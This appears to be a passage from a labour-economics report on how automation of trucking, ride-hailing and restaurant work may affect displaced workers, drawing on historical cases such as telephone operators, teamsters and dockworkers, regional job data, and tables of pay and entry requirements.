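Retail, the most common alternative for laid-off Californians, has cut its hiring the most. Hiring has fallen partly because fewer people are quitting, which also means fewer people are competing for new jobs. Still, a cook who lost a job today would find it harder to move into a shop than in 2021. Care is the exception to the fall in hiring, but few restaurant workers moved into it even when care homes were desperate for staff. The share of restaurant job changers entering nursing and residential care fell to 1.6% in 2021.

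### What happens when wages rise

Researchers can also study automation through minimum-wage increases, which make machines cheaper relative to workers. Suppose a kiosk costs $5,000 a year and saves 280 hours of a cashier's time. If the wage rises from $16 to $20 an hour, the kiosk's annual savings rise from $4,480 to $5,600, which is enough to cover its cost.

In *People Versus Machines*, Lordan and Neumark (2018) studied how state minimum wage increases between 1980 and 2015 affected US workers with no more than a high school education. They classified highly routine jobs as automatable. A $1 increase reduced the share of these workers in automatable jobs by about 0.43 percentage points. People who already held such jobs became more likely to be out of work or in a worse job. The effects were especially large for older workers in manufacturing, so the study is a weaker guide to restaurants.

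Aaronson and Phelan (2019) reached a milder conclusion in *Wage Shocks and the Technological Substitution of Low-Wage Jobs*. They separated low-wage jobs with routine mental tasks, such as a cashier's, from those with routine physical tasks. After minimum-wage increases, only the first kind declined relative to other low-wage work. Other low-wage jobs grew, so the short-run effect on individual workers' employment was small, but the pay of people who had been in the declining jobs fell relative to other workers'.

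That distinction fits what restaurants are doing now, since kiosks and voice systems take orders but leave most cooking and cleaning to people. If the same pattern holds, a counter worker is more likely to move to the kitchen or another low-paid job than to end up out of work. But both studies inferred automation from the type of job that declined and did not observe employers installing machines.

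In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?* (Clemens, Edwards and Meer, 2025) found that fast-food employment in the state fell by 2.7% relative to the rest of the country between September 2023 and September 2024. The paper's median estimate, after adjusting for earlier trends and other industries, was a loss of about 18,000 jobs.

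Sosinskiy and Reich (2025), in *A $20 Minimum Wage*, found that pay rose by 8% to 9% and menu prices by about 1.5%, with no job losses. Their disagreement with Clemens and colleagues depends partly on what California's restaurants would have done without the law, which nobody can observe. Clemens and colleagues also start their comparison when the state passed the law, so their estimate includes any cuts restaurants made before the higher wage took effect.

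Even the larger estimate, roughly 3% of the state's fast-food jobs, is small next to normal turnover. About 5.5% of US hotel and restaurant staff leave their employer in an average month, so restaurants could have cut 3% of jobs by not replacing the staff who left in a period of less than three weeks. The estimate also doesn't show how many of the jobs were replaced by machines, since restaurants can respond to higher wages by shortening their opening hours, raising prices or closing.

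### Who loses when restaurants hire less

If hotels and restaurants eliminated a tenth of their jobs in one year only by not replacing workers who left, they would hire about 1.4 million fewer people than in 2025, a 15% drop. The drop in hiring would matter most to people other employers are reluctant to hire.

Teenagers are the clearest case, with an unemployment rate of 14.1% in August 2026, compared with 4.0% for adult men and 3.5% for adult women, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Young people who already have some work experience do fairly well after losing a job. Bell and colleagues found that, across all industries in California, 63% of benefit claimants aged 16 to 23 were working again a year after spring 2020, compared with 48% of those aged 56 or over. But a 17-year-old who never gets a first job has no experience to show employers and normally can't claim unemployment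 benefits.

People returning to work after raising children, being ill or serving time in prison are in a similar position. In August 2026, about 40% of unemployed Americans were returning to the labour force or looking for their first job. Restaurants suit many of them because training is short and shifts can fit around school or other commitments. Shops may offer similar hours, but care work often requires background checks and training, and warehouse shifts can be long.

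Migrants can often get kitchen work with little English and no recognised qualifications. If automation removes counter jobs first, it may therefore affect them less than it affects native-born teenagers, at least until cooking is automated too. The effect on undocumented workers would be especially hard to measure. Official employment surveys probably include some of them but don't record legal status, and they don't appear in benefit records because they can't claim benefits.

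Restaurants also hire people who have lost other kinds of work. When telephone exchanges became automatic, some of the young women who could no longer become operators worked in restaurants instead. In 2019, 15% of US hotel workers who changed employers went to restaurants and bars, as did 8.5% of those leaving personal and laundry services and 5.5% of those leaving repair shops. About a tenth of the truckers who changed occupation moved into service jobs, which include restaurant work.

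When restaurants are struggling, fewer workers from other industries can fall back on restaurant jobs. In 2020, the share of hotel workers moving to restaurants fell to 12.6%, and the share of repair-shop workers doing so fell to 4.7%. If restaurants automated at the same time as trucking and ride-hailing, a laid-off driver who needed a few months of kitchen work would compete with cooks and cashiers for fewer openings.

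## What happened to workers in earlier mechanised occupations

Older cases of mechanisation are closer to what drivers and restaurant staff may face than the pandemic, the freight slump or Uber, which all left people with less work but didn't replace them with machines. The best-studied case is that of US telephone operators. After phone companies introduced dialling, the next generation of young women seems to have found other jobs, but the existing operators were, on average, worse off a decade later.

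People often confuse a recovery in total employment with a recovery for the workers who lost their jobs. Suppose a town loses 100 telephone operators' jobs when its exchange is automated, and later gains 100 typing jobs, which all go to women who were at school at the time. Total employment has recovered, but the former operators may still be out of work. When economists say that automation has not caused lasting unemployment, they mean that total employment recovered, which may not help a 50-year-old trucker who loses his job.

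### Telephone operators

In the early 20th century, operators connected phone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. About 2% of working women in the United States did this job in 1920. Most were under 26, and turnover was up to 40% a year, according to internal company memos. AT&T, which ran most of the network, then began installing equipment that connected local calls automatically when customers dialled. It had converted 32% of its telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

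Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, made use of the different dates on which cities converted to dialling. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town 10 miles away, waited until March 1939. The researchers collected the dates from AT&T records and local newspapers, and concentrated on about 2,850 cities with no more than 100,000 people, where phone companies usually converted everyone at once. Of these cities, 261 had converted by 1940.

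Larger cities tended to convert earlier, so the researchers adjusted for population. They also checked that young women's employment had followed similar trends in both groups of cities before the change.

#### What happened to the operators

To follow individual operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find the same women in two censuses ten years apart, which was difficult because most women changed their surname when they married. They used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to their relatives' family trees. They traced 27,473 operators, a little over one in six of those in the cities they studied, and gave extra weight to the kinds of women who were harder to trace.

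They then compared the operators with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods, using an equation of this form:

Outcome ten years later = city effect + a × (1 if an operator) + b × (1 if an operator in a city that converted) + effects of personal characteristics + error

Ten years later, telephone operators in cities that didn't convert were 24.6 percentage points more likely than their neighbours to be working as operators, compared with 15.9 points in cities that did. The 8.7-point difference is the effect of conversion (b). A local slump wouldn't distort this result much, because it would affect the neighbours too.

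The next table comes from a stricter version of the equation, which compares each operator only with her own matched neighbours. The figures are changes in percentage points, and ages are as of the first census.

| Outcome ten years later | All ages | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still an operator in the telephone industry | −8.1 | −5.0 | −8.3 | −12.0 |
| In another telephone-industry job | +1.0 | +1.4 | +0.4 | +2.3 |
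| Working at all | −3.6 | −2.8 | −3.2 | −7.5 |
| In a lower-paying occupation than before (if working) | +10.1 | +6.2 | +18.6 | +6.1 |

Older operators were the most likely to stop working. Among those aged 26 or over, the fall in employment was more than half as large as the loss of operators' jobs. The employment estimates for the two younger groups are smaller and could be due to chance.

Women who kept working tended to end up in occupations that typically paid about 5% less than the ones they would otherwise have had. This figure uses each occupation's median pay for women in 1940, so it misses any pay cut within an occupation.

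Few displaced telephone operators moved into the most similar jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross found that conversion to dial service raised operators' probability of working as an operator in another industry by only 0.3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. According to ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an article on an engineering-history website, however, many operators moved to switchboards in office buildings.

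These averages probably understate the harm to women who were still operators when their exchange converted, because they include operators who had already left. A US government survey published in 1933, which Feigenbaum and Gross summarise, covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 51 of them (65%) had work. The telephone company had taken back 18, some of them in other cities. Another 10 worked in retail, eight in clerical jobs, seven on private switchboards and four in factories, and the rest had jobs such as waitress, nurse or beautician. Many had been unemployed before finding work and earned less afterwards.

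#### Which jobs took in the next generation

Conversion to mechanical switching immediately reduced the number of young women working as telephone operators in a city by 50% to 80%. Turnover was high, so many more women lost access to this common first job than held it at any one time. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that almost 14% of white, American-born women born around 1900 had worked as operators at some point.

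They looked at what women aged 16 to 25 in later censuses did instead. The table shows how conversion changed the share of working women in each occupation, in percentage points.

| Occupation | Ages 16–25 | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.51 | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Restaurant workers | +0.81 | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.52 | +0.49 | +0.55 |
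| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Sales clerks | +0.08 | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| Office machine operators | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Other office clerks | −0.26 | −0.21 | −0.31 |

Women in their early twenties moved mostly into secretarial work, which paid about as much as operating a switchboard. Teenagers more often went into restaurant work, which paid less. Because shares add up to 100%, some occupations had to gain when operators lost. But if young women had spread across the other occupations in proportion to each occupation's size, the restaurant share would have risen by only about 0.06 percentage points.

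The share of all young women who were working hardly changed. It rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, compared with a loss of operators' jobs equal to 0.66 points. This is the main evidence that employment recovered, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9, so the data can't quite rule out that other jobs replaced none of the lost ones. The estimate also counts anyone in the labour force with an occupation as working, which may include some women who were looking for a job.

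Feigenbaum and Gross think the new jobs appeared because employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Cheaper phone calls don't explain the jobs, because telephone companies usually raised their rates after conversion. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in industries that had not previously employed secretaries in that city. For example, a doctor might have hired a stenographer to take patient notes. The researchers found no sign that wages fell as employers hired the newcomers, although their data can't rule out a 10% rise or fall.

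Employment fell after conversion in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, and results were also worse in manufacturing cities, where many of the jobs were for men. Both exceptions suggest that the next generation did well elsewhere because other employers wanted workers like them.

### Teamsters and carriage drivers

Teamsters, the predecessors of today's truckers, drove horse-drawn wagons. *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2023) uses linked US census records to trace where they went when motor trucks arrived. The number of registered trucks in the country rose from about 10,000 in 1910 to more than a million in 1920 and about 3.5 million in 1929. The number of teamsters fell from 421,983 in 1910 to 350,657 in 1920 and 177,815 in 1930.

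The obvious new job was driving a truck, and the Teamsters union pressed wagon companies to teach their drivers to do it, according to its own history, Teamsters' *Transcontinental Delivery*. But only about a tenth of the men who left for another occupation in the 1920s became truck or tractor drivers:

| New occupation, 1920–30 | Ages 26–35 | Ages 36–45 | Ages 46–55 | Ages 56–65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
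| General labourer | 15.3% | 17.8% | 22.5% | 24.9% |
| Farmer | 9.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 19.0% |
| Truck or tractor driver | 12.8% | 11.2% | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| Manager, official or proprietor | 6.0% | 8.1% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| Other | 56.4% | 48.5% | 43.8% | 43.5% |

Older men were less likely to enter the growing occupation and more likely to go into general labouring or farming, which was also declining. Like today's truckers, the men spread across many kinds of work, and no occupation took in more than a quarter of any age group.

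These figures cover only men who had another job at the next census, so they don't show how many were out of work. They also don't include pay, but teamsters were among the lowest-paid trades for which the researchers had data, so a move to labouring may not have meant a large pay cut. Men who stayed in the trade also faced falling relative pay. In five large cities, union pay rates for teamsters rose relative to other trades between 1917 and 1919, then fell below their earlier relative level and had not clearly recovered by 1931.

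The earlier rise in pay fits the researchers' theory that young people avoid an occupation they expect to disappear, so employers have to pay more to attract workers. In the 1910s, 30-year-olds were about a third less likely to have become teamsters than in the previous decade, while the oldest workers were more likely to. The First World War may also have raised demand for teamsters, though the researchers found that rail freight volumes didn't follow the same pattern as pay.

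If the theory is right, rising pay for truckers does not necessarily mean their jobs are safe. Cavounidis and colleagues found that the average age of people entering US truck driving rose by about 1.5 years between 2004–06 and 2020–22, but their evidence on truckers' pay and employment was mixed.

Cars changed passenger transport sooner. Between 1910 and 1920, the number of US carriage and hack drivers, who drove horse-drawn vehicles for passengers, fell from 35,000 to 10,000. The number of chauffeurs rose from 46,000 to 285,000, so total employment in passenger driving grew. But some carriage drivers, disproportionately older ones, became teamsters instead, an occupation that halved in the following decade. Truckers who move into taxi driving now could likewise enter an occupation that later shrinks.

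### Dockworkers

Shipping containers allowed cranes to move cargo that gangs of dockworkers had handled piece by piece. On the US Pacific coast, the dockworkers' union accepted mechanisation. ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960) allowed employers to change gang sizes and working methods and to use labour-saving devices. In return, the existing workforce got guaranteed employment and large increases in pay and benefits, according to Labor Arts, a labour-history website.

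Marc Levinson, a historian of container shipping, writes that employers also offered generous retirement benefits to encourage surplus dockworkers to leave. Men over 62 could retire early. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local-history article, estimates that the industry saved about $200 million between 1960 and 1966, while workers gained about $29 million.

According to Wikipedia's *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*, fully registered men could claim all the agreement's benefits, but partly registered men could not. New York's dockworkers won an income guarantee, and Levinson reports that a tax on containers was still paying for it in 2005. These agreements reduced dockworkers' need to find other jobs, so they provide little evidence about which occupations would have hired them.

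Better evidence on how individuals fared comes from a study of dockworkers in England and Wales, described by LSE Business Review (2017). The study followed them in linked census records from 1971 to 2011 and compared them with similar workers in other occupations. Differences in employment, unemployment and labour-force exit were small and statistically insignificant. In 1981, the dockworkers were more likely than the comparison group to have a job.

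This is the most encouraging result for displaced workers, but many dockworkers still had legal protection from redundancy in 1981. The records cover only about 1% of the population, so they would include only about 450 of the roughly 45,000 registered dockworkers Britain had in the late 1960s. With a sample that small, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of employment. It also did not compare pay, only whether people were working, unemployed, inactive or dead.

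The guarantee slowed job losses but did not prevent them, and the number of registered dockworkers fell to 9,400 by 1989. A supporter of ending the scheme told Parliament that long lines of workers had volunteered to leave, according to Hansard's *Dock Work Bill*, the official record of the debate. The government abolished the scheme that year, and by January 1992 the ports it had covered had half as many dockworkers, a minister reported in Hansard (1992).

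### How closely these cases resemble driving and food service

#### The pace of change

Most of these occupations shrank over a decade or more. The last column is an average, calculated from the first and last counts:

| Occupation | Period | Change in workers | Average fall a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US carriage and hack drivers | 1910–20 | 35,000 to 10,000 | 11.8% |
| US teamsters | 1920–30 | 350,657 to 177,815 | 6.6% |
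| British registered dockworkers | About 1969–89 | 45,000 to 9,400 | 7.5% |
| US operators in the telephone industry | 1930–40 | 182,000 to 153,000 | 1.7% |

About 10% of heavy-truck drivers now leave the occupation each year. If workers in earlier occupations had left at that rate, employers could have made the average yearly cut in teamsters' and dockworkers' jobs by not replacing those who left, but carriage drivers' jobs fell too fast for that. In Waschik and colleagues' fast scenario, long-haul trucking jobs would at times disappear faster than teamsters' jobs did in the 1920s.

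National averages can be misleading, as the telephone figures show. When a city converted, most of its young operators' jobs disappeared at once, but the number of operators nationwide fell slowly because the network was growing and many cities had not converted. ETHW reports that AT&T's operator workforce peaked only in the late 1940s, at more than 350,000.

High turnover, even at 40% a year, didn't prevent this. An exchange needed its operators until it switched to dialling, so the company couldn't let its workforce shrink gradually beforehand unless it used temporary staff. A trucking firm that replaces a ninth of its fleet each year can rely on attrition much more easily. A firm that converts a whole route or depot at once would be closer to the telephone company's position.

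#### Whether the growing jobs suited the workers

Telephone operators lost their jobs while office work for women was expanding rapidly. About 20% of US women working outside farming had white-collar jobs in 1900, compared with almost 50% in 1950. Telephone companies wanted high-school graduates with clear handwriting, quick arithmetic and good manners, which were also useful in an office.

Drivers and restaurant staff have no equally good match today, since few truckers enter the fast-growing care sector. Office and restaurant work, the two main destinations in the 1920s and 1930s, may offer fewer jobs this time.

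Almost all the operators were white, and AT&T didn't hire Black operators until after 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that young white women may have had access to more kinds of work than other women did. The study's results may therefore be too optimistic for migrant taxi drivers or kitchen staff who face discrimination.

The age difference also matters. Food-service workers are often young and change jobs frequently, so the younger operators' experience is relevant to many of them. Truckers are more like the older operators, whose employment fell the most. But that group included everyone aged 26 or over, so it can't show how a 55-year-old would fare.

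The switch from horses to motor vehicles is a weaker precedent, because trucks and cars still needed drivers. A teamster who learned to drive a truck could stay in freight, and a carriage driver could become a chauffeur.

#### Whether anyone guaranteed the jobs

The telephone operators had no guarantee like the dockworkers', although telephone companies did ask local businesses to help find work for them.

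The Pacific coast dockworkers could bargain for protection because their union controlled the docks and employers needed its agreement to change working methods. Few of the workers now at risk have that power. Unionised less-than-truckload drivers might be able to negotiate early retirement or a promise of no layoffs. Most ride-hailing drivers have no employer to make such a promise, and an agreement that covers only long-serving staff would leave out many restaurant workers.

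## How much location limits the available jobs

Some displaced telephone operators got their jobs back by moving to another city. Many people can't or won't move, so they depend on vacancies within commuting distance. In Bratanova and colleagues' Australian data, location was about as strong a predictor of truckers' next jobs as job similarity was.

Truckers live all over the United States, including in small towns where few other jobs pay as well. Ride-hailing drivers mostly work in large cities, which have many more alternatives. Restaurants are almost everywhere, but the other jobs available to their staff vary from place to place.

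### Where the driving and restaurant jobs are

The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures how concentrated an occupation is with a location quotient:

Location quotient = occupation's share of local jobs ÷ its share of all US jobs

A value of 2 means that the occupation is twice as common locally as nationally. These are the figures for heavy-truck drivers in May 2023:

| Area | Drivers | Drivers per 1,000 jobs | Location quotient |
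|---|---|---|---|
| Laredo, Texas | 5,240 | 50.1 | 3.72 |
| Western North Dakota, outside metropolitan areas | 4,800 | 42.0 | 3.12 |
| Northwest Iowa, outside metropolitan areas | 4,200 | 31.3 | 2.32 |
| Arkansas | 34,460 | 27.1 | 2.01 |
| Phoenix | 27,720 | 12.1 | 0.90 |
| New York metropolitan area | 71,270 | 7.5 | 0.56 |

Trucking matters most at border crossings, in oilfields and in inland farming states, including Nebraska and Arkansas, where Wang and colleagues found few alternative jobs. But many truckers work in or near big cities. The New York area has twice as many as all of Arkansas, and the ten metropolitan areas with the most truckers have 23% of US truckers and about 26% of all US jobs.

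These counts come from employers, so they may not show where drivers live. A long-haul driver who is away for weeks can live far from the company's terminal, so the job lets people earn a living in places with few employers. A driver who loses that job may have to rely on the few jobs nearby.

Some trucking areas have plenty of similar work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Charts of the areas with the highest location quotient for each occupation* shows that in May 2024 heavy-truck drivers were 2.7 times as common in Stockton, California, as nationally, and forklift and similar drivers were 5.9 times as common. Midland, Texas, has many trucking and oilfield jobs, but a fall in the oil price could hurt both.

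The official figures are much less useful for taxi drivers because they count only employees, who are a small minority of taxi and ride-hailing drivers. In those figures, taxi drivers' share of jobs is highest in Las Vegas, at 28 times the national share, followed by Eau Claire, Wisconsin, at 5.4 times. Robotaxi companies have started in big cities, so the drivers they affect first also have the most other jobs nearby.

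Food service varies less from place to place. It accounts for 74 of every 1,000 jobs in rural Northwest Iowa, compared with about 87 nationally, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The area has 1,070 cooks in schools, hospitals and other institutions, and their share of local jobs is almost three times the national share. They earned a median of $14.84 an hour in 2023, slightly more than restaurant cooks. Another 2,220 people worked as nursing assistants, at $17.57 an hour. A cook who loses a restaurant job there may have better local options than a trucker does.

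### What happened where Chinese imports replaced factory work

The loss of US factory jobs to Chinese imports is the best-studied case of a shock that hit some places much harder than others. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, used linked census and payroll records to follow workers and places from 2000, the year before China joined the World Trade Organization, to 2019. They divided the country into commuting zones, which are groups of counties that form a local labour market, and estimated an equation of this form:

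Change since 2000 = constant + β × rise in import competition + effects of region and manufacturing's share of jobs + error

US imports can also rise because Americans are buying more. To isolate the effect of China's growing output, the researchers used China's exports to eight other rich countries to predict each zone's import competition.

The table shows the effect of one standard deviation more import competition, roughly the difference between an average zone and a clearly exposed one. The job figures are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000.

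| Outcome | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age adults with a job (percentage points) | −1.4 | −1.0 |

The exposed places eventually gained more jobs than they had lost, but their populations also grew, so the share of adults with a job did not recover. By 2019, the effect on that share was uncertain enough that it could have been due to chance.

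More than half of the new jobs were in health and education, including hospitals, nursing homes, doctors' offices and schools. Most of the rest were in shops, especially supermarkets, and in restaurants and other leisure businesses. These industries generally paid less than manufacturing.

Few of the original factory workers moved into these jobs. Their moves out of manufacturing account for only about 6% of the growth in other employment. Most of the growth came from people who were under 18 in 2000 and from immigrants taking their first US job. As with the telephone operators, the recovery helped a new generation much more than the people already working.

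#### How the original workers fared

By 2010, people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 were about one percentage point less likely to have a job for each additional standard deviation of import competition. Most of that gap had closed by 2019. But low- and middle-earning workers were still less likely to have moved into the top third of earners, and more of the workers who started in high-paying industries had moved to lower-paying ones.

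The recovery in their employment is weak evidence that older truckers would eventually find work, because Autor and colleagues dropped people from the count after age 64. A factory worker who was 55 in 2000 left the data around 2010, before most of the recovery.

Manufacturing employment in the exposed places fell mainly because fewer young, white, US-born men without degrees went into it. This supports the argument that an industry can shrink largely by hiring fewer people.

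#### Whether trucking could do as much local damage

Driverless trucks would probably do less damage to most places than Chinese imports did. If Northwest Iowa lost 29% of its heavy-truck jobs, the highest estimate of the share that are long-haul, it would lose about 0.9% of all its jobs. The national loss would be about 0.4%, so the area's loss would be about 0.5 percentage points larger. Converted to a share of all local jobs, the manufacturing losses from one standard deviation of Chinese import competition had reached about 1.1% by 2010.

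When drivers lose work, businesses that depend on them could also suffer. Driverless trucks don't stop for meals, so truck-stop restaurants in the same towns could lose customers. Restaurants and shops provided many of the new jobs in former factory towns. If they automate too, a trucking town would have to rely more on health and education for new jobs, but few former truckers have gone into healthcare.

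### Whether displaced workers move away

Workers in places that lost factories became less likely to take a job elsewhere, although economists had expected them to leave. In the first two years, a one-standard-deviation increase in import competition reduced moves to jobs in other areas by 0.4% to 0.6% of the working-age population. The reduction was still 0.3% in 2019. Fewer people also moved in, which lowered employment more than the drop in departures raised it.

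Autor and colleagues suggest several reasons why workers may not move, but their data can't show which is right. Moving costs money and takes people away from family and friends. Benefits and falling living costs may make it easier to stay. Other places where the workers' skills would be useful may also be losing jobs. The last reason would be especially important for truckers if carriers across the country automated at once, because a driver laid off in Iowa would find fewer long-haul vacancies in Nebraska and Arkansas too.

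Other studies the researchers cite found that less-educated Americans did move in response to mass layoffs and to the rise and fall of coal mining. Workers could therefore respond differently to driverless trucks than they did to imports, particularly if some regions keep hiring drivers.

#### Schooling, age and home ownership

People with degrees tend to move more in response to changes in local job opportunities than people without them, and immigrants more than people born in the United States. In the import study, the fall in moves was largest among workers without a college education and among US-born white and Black workers. Most truckers have no degree, which suggests that many would stay where they are. Taxi drivers may be more willing to move, since so many were born abroad, but they have less need to if they already live in a large city.

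*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites a study of mass layoffs in Germany by Gathmann and colleagues. Four years after the layoffs, employment among workers aged 51 to 65 was still 3.4 percentage points lower, while workers under 50 lost almost no employment because they were more willing to move. Older workers are also less likely to retrain or change occupation, so they have fewer ways to make up for a lack of local jobs.

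Owning a home could make moving harder still. Suppose a driver owes $100,000 on a house worth $130,000. If local job losses reduce its value by 15%, selling it would leave $10,500 before fees, instead of $30,000. The driver would then have to pay for housing in a place with more jobs and probably higher prices. A renter could leave without that loss, though falling rent would also be a reason to stay.

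#### Travelling further instead

A longer commute can replace a move, but it makes less sense for low-paid or part-time work. Driving 40 miles each way, five days a week for 50 weeks, is 20,000 miles a year. If fuel and wear cost 30 cents a mile, the commute costs $6,000 a year. That is an eighth of a $48,000 salary, but nearly a third of what a fast-food counter worker earns in a year at 25 hours a week.

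Truckers can therefore look for work farther from home than most restaurant workers can. A teenager without a car may have to choose from the few employers within walking distance or on a bus route, even in a city with thousands of vacancies.

### Measures of the capacity to adapt

Manning and Aguirre combined savings, age, transferable skills and local job density into one index for 356 US occupations. They first measured how far each occupation is from the average on each factor, in standard deviations, and then combined the results:

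Average score = (savings + transferable skills + local job density − share of workers aged 55 or over) ÷ 4

The final index ranks these averages from 0 to 1. A score of 0.75 means the average worker in the occupation has more capacity to adapt than 75% of US workers.

Savings exclude a person's home, business and vehicles, so an owner-operator's truck doesn't count. The skills measure compares each occupation's O*NET ratings with those of all the others, giving more weight to large and growing occupations. Density is the number of workers per square mile in the places where people in the occupation work.

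Manning and Aguirre built the index to study workers whose tasks AI language models could affect, so the occupations they list with scores are mostly office and professional jobs and don't include drivers or food-service workers. The four factors still suggest how these groups might compare. Age would lower truckers' scores and raise those of restaurant workers, who are younger but whose low pay makes it hard to save. City ride-hailing drivers would score well on density, though most are self-employed and the index uses employer data to measure density.

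There is good evidence that population density affects how displaced workers fare. In Sweden, Athey and colleagues found that displaced workers in sparsely populated areas lost substantially more earnings than those in dense areas, even when the workers and their employers were otherwise similar. Moretti and Yi found that larger US labour markets helped people find new jobs after their employer closed. The benefit was greatest for graduates and people with specialised skills, so it may be smaller for someone whose main experience is driving for Uber.

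The index is less useful for predicting what will happen to a particular driver, because it gives every trucker the same score, whether they are 30 and live in Chicago or 60 and live in rural Nebraska. It also calculates density only for metropolitan areas and smaller towns with their surrounding counties. Leaving out the most rural areas probably makes truckers' prospects look better than they are.

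Location also affects how much competition drivers would face from office workers. Manning and Aguirre found that workers with high exposure to AI and little capacity to adapt are most common in college towns and state capitals, such as Springfield, Illinois. A laid-off driver in Springfield might compete with more former clerks than one in Seattle would.

### A trucker in Iowa and a ride-hailing driver in Phoenix

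A 55-year-old long-haul driver in a small town in Northwest Iowa has fewer jobs nearby than someone who drives full time for Uber in Phoenix. The Iowa area had 134,390 jobs in May 2023, while Phoenix had about 2.3 million, or 17 times as many.

The Iowa figures below and the heavy-truck figure for Phoenix are official counts. The other Phoenix figures are estimates that assume each occupation is as common there as it is nationally.

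| Occupation | Jobs in Northwest Iowa | Median hourly pay in Northwest Iowa | Jobs in Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-truck drivers | 4,200 | $23.20 | 27,720 |
| Highway maintenance workers | 730 | $26.51 | About 2,300 |
| Construction equipment operators | 580 | $23.68 | About 6,800 |
| School bus drivers | 470 | $23.33 | About 5,600 |
| Light-truck drivers, mostly delivery | 500 | $18.44 | About 15,000 |
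| Shuttle drivers and chauffeurs | 130 | $14.37 | About 3,100 |
| Home health and personal care aides | 1,750 | $16.45 | About 55,000 |

Among the Iowa jobs, maintaining highways, operating construction equipment and driving school buses pay at least as much per hour as trucking, but together they provide only 1,780 jobs. If a tenth of those opened up each year, there would be about 180 vacancies. School bus drivers usually work only a few hours a day, so their annual pay is lower than the hourly rate suggests.

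If 29% of the area's truckers do long-haul work, about 1,220 jobs are at risk and nearly 3,000 local trucking jobs are not. At the usual turnover rate, those local jobs would provide another 300 openings a year, for a total of about 480.

If the long-haul jobs disappeared evenly over ten years, the area would lose about 120 a year, and many of those would be jobs that drivers were leaving anyway, through retirement or for other reasons. If the jobs disappeared in two years, the area would lose about 610 a year. Even if some drivers retired, the rest would compete with the usual applicants for the 480 openings, many of which would be too far from the drivers' homes.

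Factory work is the most realistic fallback because it makes up an unusually large share of jobs in the area. The area has 18,890 production jobs, with median pay of $21.00 an hour, about 9% less than truckers earn. A 55-year-old could have trouble getting one, though, because older displaced workers are less likely than younger ones to find work again.

The Phoenix driver has far more jobs to choose from. Average pay there was $32.47 an hour in May 2024, close to the national average of $32.66, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages in Phoenix-Mesa-Chandler* (2025), so national medians are a reasonable guide to local pay. Those medians are about $44,000 a year for delivery drivers, $37,000 for shuttle drivers and $35,000 for care aides.

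Waymo has more than 500 cars in Phoenix. If each does as much work as Waymo's cars in California, the fleet replaces roughly 1,000 full-time drivers. Delivery and shuttle companies in Phoenix employ about 18,000 drivers. If a tenth of those jobs opened up each year, there would be 1,800 vacancies, which would be enough if robotaxis displaced drivers gradually and few other people applied. But Phoenix had 105,700 unemployed people in November 2025, about 15,500 more than a year earlier, according to state figures published by Gila Valley Central (2026).

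The Iowa driver could move to Phoenix, but heavy-truck drivers there earned an average of $53,650 in 2023, only about $3,300 more than in Northwest Iowa. Higher housing costs could easily use up the difference, and a 55-year-old driver would have perhaps ten years of work left to recover the cost of moving.

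## Licences, qualifications and other conditions of entry

The trucker in Northwest Iowa could apply to drive a school bus fairly quickly because they already have a commercial driver's licence (CDL). The ride-hailing driver in Phoenix has about 12 times as many school bus jobs nearby, but would have to get a CDL first. Entry requirements like this one affect which local jobs a displaced worker can take.

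Truckers can start several jobs within weeks, but most of those jobs pay much less than trucking. Jobs that pay as well or better usually require a commercial driver's licence or at least a year of training, or have very few vacancies. Restaurant workers are less likely to take a pay cut, because almost any job they train for pays more than serving at a counter.

### What each job requires

In May 2025, heavy-truck drivers earned a median of $28.19 an hour and fast-food counter workers earned $15.00, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Neither job normally requires a degree.

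| Job | Usual requirements | Training | Median hourly pay | Compared with heavy trucking | Compared with fast-food counter work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | High school diploma | Usually short | $17.21 | −39% | +15% |
| Warehouse and freight labourers | None | Up to a month | $19.35 | −31% | +29% |
| Nursing assistants | State-approved course and exam | Weeks to months | $20.32 | −28% | +35% |
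| Delivery drivers | Ordinary driving licence, clean driving record | Up to a month | $21.57 | −23% | +44% |
| Forklift drivers | Employer's own training | Usually short | $22.32 | −21% | +49% |
| School bus drivers | CDL with two endorsements | Shorter for CDL holders | $23.04 | −18% | +54% |
| Transit and intercity bus drivers | CDL with one endorsement | Shorter for CDL holders | $28.39 | +1% | +89% |
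| Construction equipment operators | High school diploma, often a CDL | 1 to 12 months, or a 3- to 4-year apprenticeship | $28.66 | +2% | +91% |
| Diesel mechanics | High school diploma | More than a year | $29.70 | +5% | +98% |
| Electricians | Apprenticeship, and a licence in most states | 4 to 5 years | $30.38 | +8% | +103% |
| Plumbers | Apprenticeship, and a licence in most states | 4 to 5 years | $30.67 | +9% | +104% |
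| Crane operators | Experience in a related job, and a licence in some places | Depends on experience | $32.73 | +16% | +118% |
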